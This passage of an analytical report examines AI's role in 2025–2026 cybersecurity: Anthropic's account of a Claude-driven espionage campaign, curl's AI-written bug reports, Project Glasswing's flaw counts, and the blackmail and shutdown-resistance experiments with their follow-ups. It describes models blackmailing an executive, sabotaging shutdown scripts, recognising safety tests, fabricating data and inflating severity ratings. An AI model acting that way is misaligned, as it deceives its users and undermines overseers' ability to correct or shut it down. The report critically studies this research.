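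Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude. Its records would not include any time the attackers spent writing their software, checking results or working with other tools. The company also had signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions met their goals. The human share of the work could therefore be much larger than 10–20%.

### The correction and the invented results

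The announcement originally stated that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure was hundreds of times too high. The full report had the lower rate from the start, so somebody probably made the mistake when summarising it.

The error in the request rate matters because Anthropic used the rate as evidence. In the full report, it wrote that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". Several requests a second is still too fast for a person typing instructions, so some kind of software must have been sending them. But a simple network scanner with no AI can go much faster. A record of Claude reading a result and choosing what to try next would distinguish an agent from a script. Anthropic described such behaviour in general terms but published no extracts that show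 it.

Anthropic also admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some of the passwords it reported obtaining didn't work, and some of its supposed discoveries were public information. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The admission makes Anthropic's account more believable, because an advertisement for Claude's abilities would have left it out. It also makes the percentage less convincing, because work that produced false results is included in it. The attackers had to check everything Claude told them, and Anthropic would not have seen any checking they did outside Claude.

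### Should Anthropic have published more?

When security companies report on a break-in, they usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the internet addresses the attackers used and digital fingerprints of their files. Other organisations can search their own records for these to find out whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic's 13-page report includes no indicators and names no victims. Critics complained that defenders couldn't use it and nobody could check it.

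There are good reasons to withhold such details. Naming victims may attract more attackers to them, and they may have spoken to Anthropic only in confidence. If addresses are published while investigators are still at work, spies learn which ones to abandon. The exact instructions that misled Claude would have been useful mainly to imitators. The fingerprints might have helped very little, since the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that companies also use to test their own defences. Anthropic had informed the authorities, industry partners and the affected organisations, so some of the people who most needed the details may have received them privately.

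But Anthropic could warn only the victims it knew about. If the group had also attacked an organisation without using Claude, a published list of addresses might have been that organisation's only chance to detect the attack. Outsiders also can't assess the attribution to China without technical evidence. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the story too. It argued in the same report that Claude's abilities make it "crucial for cyber defense" and advised security teams to start using AI.

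The missing indicators wouldn't have settled the main dispute, because an internet address can show that somebody attacked but not how much of the work an AI did. To support the 80–90% figure, Anthropic could have explained what it counted as tactical work, reported the number of human instructions and model actions in each intrusion, and published a few edited extracts from the records. Withholding the addresses was defensible, but Anthropic had much less reason to withhold these details, which need not have identified a victim or taught an attacker much. A government agency with access to the full records could also have publicly confirmed the count.

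### What investigators saw in 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast in 2025 that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities by 2027, and so increase attacks on unpatched systems. As late as 3 November 2026, experts had not seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

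Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It found that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally designed to test defences that lets AI agents operate hacking tools. These agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel", and the tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker already had. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

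Investigators can more easily establish that attackers used AI when they can identify a specific tool. In October 2026, an attack reportedly disrupted the European Commission's payroll, leave and other personnel systems for more than ten days. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a POLITICO report that CERT-EU, which handles computer emergencies for EU institutions, identified a publicly available AI hacking platform called Artex. This is evidence about one attack, whereas the ransomware paper had only labels for whole gangs. It doesn't show how closely a person directed Artex, so the Commission spokesperson's phrase "AI-generated cyber campaign" may go too far.

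A count of AI-assisted attacks based on this kind of evidence also depends heavily on which kinds of assistance leave traces. The frameworks are noisy, so investigators will notice an agent that tries every way into a network, but they will mostly miss a criminal who uses a chatbot to write a better phishing email.

The marked rise in late 2026 doesn't support the ransomware figure. If most attacks had already been AI-driven in 2024 in the NCSC's sense, with agents doing the hacking, there would have been little room for such a rise. The 80% could be right only if any use of AI by a gang counts, the loose definition Hutchins objected to. Anthropic described agents that search for weaknesses and exploit them with ordinary tools in 2025, and by late 2026 investigators were finding them in many organisations. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible but doesn't confirm its percentage.

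It is still uncertain how far these newer agents work alone. According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), some of the attacks reported to the NCSC took services offline, while others gave intruders a foothold for further "agent- or human-driven activity". An agent that finds a way in and then hands over to a person has automated one stage of an attack, and the later stages may need more judgement.

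The NCSC and Anthropic largely agree on novelty. Anthropic wrote that the spies' own development work had gone into "integration rather than novel capabilities". Sceptics can fairly quote this against the claim that AI invented a new form of attack, but it doesn't refute the claim that Claude did most of the work, because an agent can do that with old tools.

Calling an attack "not novel" can also reassure people more than it should. Suppose breaking into a small charity takes £5,000 of a skilled hacker's time and earns £1,000, so no sensible criminal would do it. If an agent can do the same job for £50, the charity faces a new threat, even though the method is ten years old. Anthropic similarly warned that groups with less experience and money could now potentially run large campaigns. The NCSC's evidence on cost and speed supports this, and the agency described the frameworks as "an uplift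 in capability".

The agency's description also covers only the attacks it had seen by November. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Attackers who can use models this strong may soon no longer need to rely on familiar weaknesses, although a test network is not a defended company and most criminals use cheaper models than those the institute tests.

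## Flaws found by AI: curl's junk reports and Project Glasswing

AI models that help attackers search for weaknesses can also read a program's code and report flaws to the people who maintain it. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, receive many of these reports. Their maintainers are often volunteers, and they have to check each one. False reports wasted much of their time in 2025, and by mid-2026 accurate reports were taking up even more of it.

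Both things happened to curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that its code library has thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. A small security team handles the reports.

### Why curl stopped paying for reports

curl used to pay a bounty for valid reports. In July 2025 Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, complained that AI-written junk was exhausting the maintainers. Such reports cost almost nothing to write, but somebody has to read the code to reject them. Suppose a person with a chatbot produces a report in five minutes, and two maintainers each need an hour to establish that it is false. Twelve reports would then cost the sender one hour and the project 24. With a bounty on offer, the sender needs only an occasional success to come out ahead.

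curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. Stenberg wasn't against AI tools. By then he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a news report quoted by Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

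The project moved its reports to the code-sharing site GitHub, found that this worked badly, and went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*). The junk then stopped, and in April *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) described more and better reports. The share that turned out to be vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15–16%, according to a summary on daily.dev, and the volume had doubled again. Most of the rest weren't junk either, since over 40% of the reports curl received in 2026 described real bugs that weren't security problems.

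Ending the bounty probably explains only part of this. Removing a reward should reduce the number of reports, but the number went up. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, also saw less junk and more valid reports, according to Briefly's *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work*. Stenberg's poll on the social network Mastodon found the same trend in dozens of projects, including Firefox and Django. These projects are unlikely to have all cancelled a bounty at once. A poll like this is weak evidence, but better tools are the most plausible common cause.

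### Accurate reports take longer

An accurate report takes a maintainer more work than a false one because it needs a fix, a test, a public advisory and usually a CVE number. In May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quoted. Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

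Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that by October, 22 vulnerabilities were waiting for one release. The maintainers had already tried taking a break in July, when they refused all vulnerability reports. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up during the month, though he admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. Support contracts stayed in force during the break, and he had thought worried companies might buy them, but none did.

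Since 26 October curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, before a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure normally keeps a flaw private until it is fixed. Stenberg accepted, in a post collected with his *curl on OSS-Scanner*, that the change gives attackers slightly more time, but he hoped that outsiders would help assess and fix the flaws. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, and many involved combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. The policy depends on reporters recognising serious flaws and sending them privately. Stenberg sees little risk that they will report a serious flaw in public by mistake, because reporters almost never understate their findings.

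### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. It said Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic claimed that only the most skilled human researchers were better at finding and exploiting flaws.

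Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and tests, but kept the model off general sale. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never done this before. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their software before attackers had anything as good. Anthropic also withheld the details of most of the flaws because they had no fixes yet. Both decisions were reasonable, but calling a product too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and outsiders were left with little to test.

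On 22 May Anthropic opened a public ledger that lets outsiders check part of the claim later. For each finding it reports or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but changing even one letter of it would change the hash. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the description is the original one.

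A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the description since it published the hash, but not that the flaw is serious or even real. The dates in the ledger come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash, as Anthropic (2026) notes. Proving when a hash first appeared would require a saved copy of the page.

curl provided an early outside test. In May, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, described a Mythos scan that someone else had run for the project. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it didn't call vulnerabilities, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about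 Mythos was "primarily marketing", although he considered all modern AI tools much better at finding flaws than traditional ones.

He acknowledged that this was only one program. curl was also a hard test, because other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the preceding months and had probably found the easy bugs. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a much worse flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The curl project rated it high severity, the third such rating since 2021, and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely because it required so many conditions to be right. He presumed that Anthropic's AI had helped find the flaw. If so, the May scan had made the company's tools look weaker than they were.

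### Small models and isolated code

AISLE, a security company with its own AI tools, tested whether finding the flaws in Anthropic's announcement required a model like Mythos. It gave the relevant pieces of code to small, cheap models that anyone can download. All eight models, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that Anthropic had showcased, according to a passage quoted in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. Results were mixed on a 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that one model worked out the whole problem and essentially proposed the real fix, while another called the code "robust".

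Many sceptics, including Bruce Schneier, quoted AISLE's work, according to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. But the models in that work had much less to do than Mythos. AISLE stated that it gave them the flawed function directly, "often with contextual hints", whereas a model given a whole operating system first has to choose which code to examine. The caveat drew criticism in a Hacker News thread started by evelinag (2026).

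A model also has to avoid flagging sound code. A commenter in the *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* discussion pointed out that AISLE's models caught the flaw in 18 of 18 tests but also raised false alarms in 12 of 18. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model with those rates would flag all ten and about 6,660 sound ones, so a maintainer would have to check 667 warnings for each real flaw, which would be even worse than curl's junk reports.

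AISLE's rerun does show that Mythos isn't needed to understand these flaws once somebody has located them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's Stanislav Fort argued more broadly that the advantage lies in the system around a model, which can choose the code and supply the hints automatically. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because people at AISLE had chosen the code using Anthropic's published results.

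AISLE has better evidence in its work on curl. Its engineers and tools have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. Fort later distinguished this record from what he called "toy experiments with tiny models". It is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't far ahead of everyone else at finding flaws, but it doesn't show that a cheap model could do the same alone, since Stenberg credits AISLE's skilled staff as well as its tools.

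### A finding that experts could check

Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK led to much less argument. HAWK was a proposed US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The model had found it in 60 hours of work with one researcher, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

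Halving a key's strength cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. If a 128-bit key takes about 2^128 steps to break, a 64-bit key takes only about 2^64. Cryptographers could check the attack against HAWK's published design without access to Mythos. Nobody had put HAWK into use, so Anthropic could publish the details without endangering anyone. When a flaw is in a program that millions of people run, the finder can't safely publish the details, and outsiders can't check them, until most of those people have installed a fix.

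### Counting the fixes

By the autumn, critics were asking why maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws that Anthropic had found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger as of 2 November, of which 217 were labelled "fixed". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not yet marked fixed, and that Anthropic had still to report 193. The rest were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Patrick Garrity, who made the count for VulnCheck, called the result "a staggering failure".

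Anthropic's own dashboard showed 629 patched flaws on the same date. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two sources and found that VulnCheck had quoted the ledger correctly but used its narrower count of fixes, so the success rate depends heavily on which counts are used to calculate it.

| Fixes counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 37,966 candidate flaws | 0.6% |
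| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 5,083 ledger entries fixed or reported | 4.3% |
| 629 patched, according to the dashboard | 5,087 flaws reported | 12.4% |

The first rate is a poor measure of maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Most of the 37,966 candidates are possible flaws that a model flagged and no outside firm has reviewed.

Even 12.4% is low, but many of the reports were new. In early September the ledger had only about 2,300 entries marked as fixed or reported, so more than half of the November total was added in the following two months, which is less than the usual 90-day deadline. VulnCheck counted just 15 new fixes in this period, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had noticed the mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. Another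 possible cause is that Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only when its disclosure period ends, which can be after the patch. Anthropic could settle this by explaining what "fixed" means in the ledger.

VulnCheck also appears to have misread the 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own, so the duplicates are evidence of poor sorting. Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. He has separate evidence for that concern, since he found 18 flaws in the September ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

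### Exaggeration or too few people?

Anthropic blames the slow progress on a shortage of people to check its findings. By October its scanning programme for open-source projects had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by hand. It was already sending unchecked findings in bulk to maintainers who asked for them, which moved much of the checking to people with even less time. If maintainers kept patching about 100 flaws a month, as they did in the autumn, the remaining 4,458 reports would take almost four years, though they will probably close many without a patch.

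The experience of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supports the idea that staffing matters. Mozilla shipped 271 fixes for flaws found with Mythos in a single April release, according to the website devtake. It has paid engineers, whereas many open-source projects have one or two volunteers. Fixes that companies make in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's ledger, so VulnCheck's count leaves out what may be the most successful part of the project, though outsiders can't check much of it. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified through Glasswing, far more than the public ledger lists.

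But the number of people can't be the whole explanation. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. That is eight reports per project, about the same as Anthropic's average of 7.5. Cornelißen attributes the fix rate to careful checking and to including a reproducible demonstration in every report. These are his own figures, and the projects he reported to may be more active or have had longer to respond. Still, the figures suggest that maintainers fix more flaws when they receive better reports.

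The severity ratings show clearer evidence of exaggeration. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, according to Garrity. Part of this gap would appear even if Claude were as likely to underrate a flaw as overrate it, because Anthropic prioritises the flaws that look most serious, and this selects many that Claude has overrated. But the gap is probably too large for this selection to explain fully, and Anthropic acknowledges that some maintainers consider its ratings inflated.

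Anthropic's claim that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws still holds after correcting for false reports and overstated severity. In May the company reported that Mythos had found 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,752 of them and confirmed 62.4% as both real and that severe, according to an article reposted on longform.social. If the others were similar, the true number would be about 3,900. However, Anthropic had announced "thousands" in April, before outsiders could see any of this evidence.

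Reviewers can also agree that a finding is real and disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. Anthropic's dashboard gives a 94.2% "true positive" rate for the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed. The rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck doubted the rate, partly because curl had rejected 19 of the first 34 findings it published from an Anthropic scan in November.

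The curl project assessed all 45 findings from that scan and accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs without security consequences, three weren't bugs, and for one, the recommended change would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent. So 91% of the findings identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought the reports were good but "way too eager" to call problems vulnerabilities. He also noted that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, so in this case it overstated how many were vulnerabilities more than how severe they were.

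VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVE-listed flaws it credited to Anthropic. This could mean that most of the flaws were minor, or that maintainers fixed them before attackers learned of them, which was Glasswing's purpose. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers use, so it has an interest in promoting that measure. The low count of fixes mainly reflects a shortage of people, how recently the flaws were reported and a strict definition of "fixed". The severity ratings are a better reason to accuse Anthropic of exaggerating.

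### How long to wait for a fix

OpenAI had expected its models to find many flaws in other people's software, and on 9 June 2025 it published a policy for reporting them. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes the policy, which covers open-source and commercial products, and flaws found by people as well as by AI. OpenAI tells the maker privately first and sets no deadline by default, arguing that AI will find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix properly. It may still publish a flaw when it decides that this is in the public interest.

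Anthropic starts with the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. It allows another 14 days if a maintainer is making progress, and can change the deadline in extenuating circumstances, according to VulnCheck. It plans to introduce a 30-day period for high-severity and critical flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

OpenAI's open-ended disclosure schedule is easier on volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle. A deadline puts pressure on people who are ignoring a flaw, but it doesn't give a project more engineers to fix it. However, OpenAI offers the same schedule to large companies, which were often slow to fix flaws before Project Zero set deadlines. OpenAI could still threaten to publish, but a vendor can't know when it would. It would make more sense to set deadlines for companies with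 paid staff and give volunteers more flexibility.

Waiting is also becoming riskier as AI tools improve. Stenberg expects that someone else would have made the 45 findings Anthropic sent to curl, because many people now have capable models. He also sees researchers use AI to look for mistakes in curl's fixes as soon as curl announces them, and attackers can do the same. These risks support Anthropic's shorter deadline for the most serious flaws, provided the severity ratings are right. Nearly all the flaws in Garrity's comparison would have to be fixed within 30 days under Claude's ratings, but only about half would under the maintainers' ratings.

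## Blackmail and shutdown tests, and what follow-up studies found

The curl team could settle most arguments about a reported flaw by reading the code, but reading code can't show what a language model would do if its operators threatened to replace it. Researchers therefore invent a situation, run the model through it many times and count what happens. Two such experiments became famous in 2025. In one, models blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down, and in the other, models sabotaged a script that would have switched them off partway through some maths problems. Few people dispute the counts, but there is disagreement about why the models behaved this way. Most of the follow-up studies found more ordinary reasons than a wish to survive.

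### The executive's affair

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They tested 16 leading models from several developers, giving each access to an invented company's emails and the power to act on its own, iAfrica reported. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model also learned that the company's other decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them wouldn't change their minds.

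Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A run counted only if another model judged the response to be blackmail and a keyword check found a threat sent to the right address.

Lynch and colleagues also tried a version in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would pursue the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This is the best evidence in the study for self-preservation, because the model had no task to protect. But some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for the company, and others doubted what the emails said about the replacement. The researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup.

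In a more extreme version, the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict over goals. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and thought it even less likely to occur than the blackmail scenario. The company also said it had not seen such behaviour in real use of Claude.

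iAfrica wrote that most models chose blackmail "despite having potential alternatives", although the researchers had deliberately closed off the obvious ones. Notebookcheck was more careful about an earlier test, in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs. It explained that the model normally preferred polite appeals to management, and turned to blackmail only when the testers removed such options. The percentages are still easy to misunderstand. A rate of 96% means that Claude Opus 4 nearly always resorted to blackmail in one carefully built situation. It doesn't measure how often such a situation would arise.

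### What drove the blackmail

Mia Hopman and colleagues later removed a single prompt instruction, which told the model to consider "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate then fell from 86% to 18%, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum. The original prompt had not told the model to blackmail anyone, but the instruction to think about the threat to its goals accounted for about four-fifths of the cases. A rate of 18% is still far too high for an assistant with access to a company's mail.

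Hopman's team also built four more realistic settings in which an agent could scheme to preserve itself or gain resources. The agents almost never did, and the highest rate was 3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt passages written to encourage independence and devotion to a goal could raise the rates sharply, but passages taken from real products rarely did. *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of five agents, also found that a long-term goal in the prompt is the strongest driver of scheming, but it reports a noticeable amount even without one. The baseline rate therefore seems to depend on the setting and on what the researchers count as scheming.

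Many models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" before sending the threat. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such sentences made any difference. The paper studied the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. This reasoning varies from run to run, so a single chain of thought shows only one of many routes to an action.

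The team collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models. They cut each one off just before a given sentence and had the model write the rest again, 100 times per sentence, a method called resampling. If blackmail becomes rarer when the model writes something else at that point, the sentence probably mattered. Models often bring a deleted idea back a few lines later, so the researchers kept removing it until it stopped reappearing.

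Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions, fewer than for any other kind of sentence, and their absence hardly changed the outcome. The researchers measured a change of about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of outcomes have the same frequencies. If a model had been blackmailing in half of its runs, a value of 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned how to use the affair had a larger effect, so the sentences about self-preservation look more like justifications than causes.

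This doesn't rule out self-preservation, because the threat of shutdown stayed in the emails throughout, and a model could respond to it without writing about survival. The four models were also publicly downloadable and did not include Claude.

Anthropic has since changed its training. In May 2026, heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that the company blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. But Anthropic had declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested. In its report on the model, quoted by Willison, the company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of this kind. A perfect score may therefore reflect better training, a model that recognises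 a well-known test, or both.

Other developers have the same problem. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research ran a version of the test in 2026 and gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for recognising it and adjusting its answers. The doubt also applies to the original alarming result, since a model that treats the emails as fiction may send the threat because it seems to fit the plot.

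### Switching off a maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI agents, published its first shutdown results in May 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems. After the third, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next one. In one version the prompt also told the model to allow this. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, gave the number of runs out of 100 in which each model sabotaged the shutdown:

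| Model | Told to allow shutdown | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 7 | 79 |
| OpenAI codex-mini | 12 | 30 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 1 | Not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

When told to allow its shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100 runs. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 14%, but the instruction clearly had a large effect, cutting the rate by about nine-tenths. Most surprisingly, it didn't cut the rate to zero. Palisade believed this was the first time anyone had seen AI models prevent their own shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it.

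Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the finding as "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves". The counts can't establish this, because a model trying only to finish its maths would have produced the same counts.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested that simpler explanation in a similar setup. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs without the instruction to allow shutdown and in 84% with it. When it didn't comply, its chain of thought showed it looking for a way to complete the maths or save its progress, and often considering whether the warning was a puzzle it was supposed to solve.

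The original prompt had told the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote the prompt to make clear that the shutdown came first. They also told the model to keep asking for the next problem, because it sometimes stopped responding, treating silence as the way to accept a shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced, which should have triggered a survival drive if the model had one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting, in 500 runs each. In another version, the shutdown order came only after the maths was finished, and all three models obeyed it every time.

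These results are strong because each tests a different consequence of the same explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't claim their wording would work everywhere. They saw the behaviour as a warning about accidents in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. They may have had some interest in finding a benign explanation for a Google model's behaviour, but other researchers can repeat the experiment.

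### Palisade's reply and later runs

A Palisade researcher replied that the group had never put forward the survival theory, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete their task. But he objected to the inference from the improved prompt, arguing that there are so many possible prompts that somebody can nearly always find one that produces a particular behaviour and another that removes it. So it matters how long researchers searched for a prompt. He wrote that Palisade had found the shutdown result on roughly its second attempt, but accepted that outsiders couldn't know this.

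Palisade had also tested clearer instructions, in a study of 13 models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thorstad summarises the results. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to comply even if doing so interrupted its task, but in only 2% when told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

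Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks this is weak evidence that people would be unable to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. He argues that no harm was at stake in the maths test, that it was a single study of a single task, that most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and that the DeepMind experiment had shown that clearer instructions could eliminate the resistance. The first three points are fair. The fourth is weaker because Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, and an instruction that most people would consider perfectly clear failed two times in three with that model.

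In February 2026 Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance on a robot. Explicit instructions again made it rarer but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

The public mostly heard the survival theory. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that chatbots might be developing a "survival drive" and attributed the claim to Palisade Research. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* (2025) made much the same claim, citing other media. In a December 2025 appeal for donations, Palisade quoted US congressman Scott Perry, who had told a House hearing that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. In the maths test, the models were pursuing a goal that the researchers had given them.

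### The comparison with talking apes

In July 2025 twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticised this whole line of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). The paper compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as a new compound word. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

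They first complain that studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals people don't want, rely too much on anecdotes. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser. A striking transcript also doesn't show what the researchers did to produce it.

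The second complaint is about missing controls. If researchers compare a model only with perfect behaviour, any lapse can look like scheming. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version of the shutdown test, in which the model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If it wavered between the desserts as often as between continuing the maths and allowing shutdown, the shutdown result would mainly show how models handle conflicting orders. They make a similar point about the blackmail study, whose scenario put the model under strong pressure and left it few other ways to reach its goal.

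Researchers also lacked a theory of what would count as scheming, and described their results in terms normally used for human minds. The blackmail study described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". Summerfield and colleagues compared a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. They argued that researchers should show that a model represented the facts accurately while giving a false account of them before calling its behavior deception.

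They did not argue that scheming is impossible, and they accepted that quick, preliminary studies are sometimes justified when models improve every few months. Their demand for controls is stronger for claims about causes or frequency than for the claim that a safeguard can fail. If a developer states that its model never blackmails anyone, a single genuine case refutes the statement without a control group. The blackmail study refuted such an assumption about 16 models but was much less informative about motives.

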